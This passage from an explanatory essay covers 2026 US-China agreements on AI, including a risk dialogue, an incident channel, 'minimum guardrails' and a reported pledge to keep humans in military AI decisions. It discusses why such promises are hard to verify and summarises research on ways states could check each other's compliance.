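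After Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments published what they had agreed. They would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

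In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel imposes limits or includes verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely. Such steps need little legibility because each side decides what to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip export restrictions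 shortly before the meeting, and Ng (2026) lists them among the disputes still open in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

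A promise that humans will choose the targets of missiles is one of the hardest promises about AI for two rivals to verify. An outsider watching a launch cannot tell whether an officer chose the target or merely approved a computer's choice in a few seconds. Inspectors would need access to command systems and weapons software to find out, and Vaynman and Volpe, like Harack and colleagues, expect states to refuse it. The promise may still be useful if both governments fear losing control of their own weapons, because each would then have a reason to keep it even if the other could not check.

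American officials have cited concerns about verification as a reason to be cautious about larger commitments. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause advanced AI if it became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A chip register and monitored data centres would address that worry much more directly than a promise about military decisions.

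Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on this together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that inspectors could check. It groups verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and considers how the two countries could develop them in ways both would trust. Shih and colleagues call for more research and testing, and for discussions with the public authorities and companies that would have to make the arrangements work. They do not present the methods as ready for a treaty.
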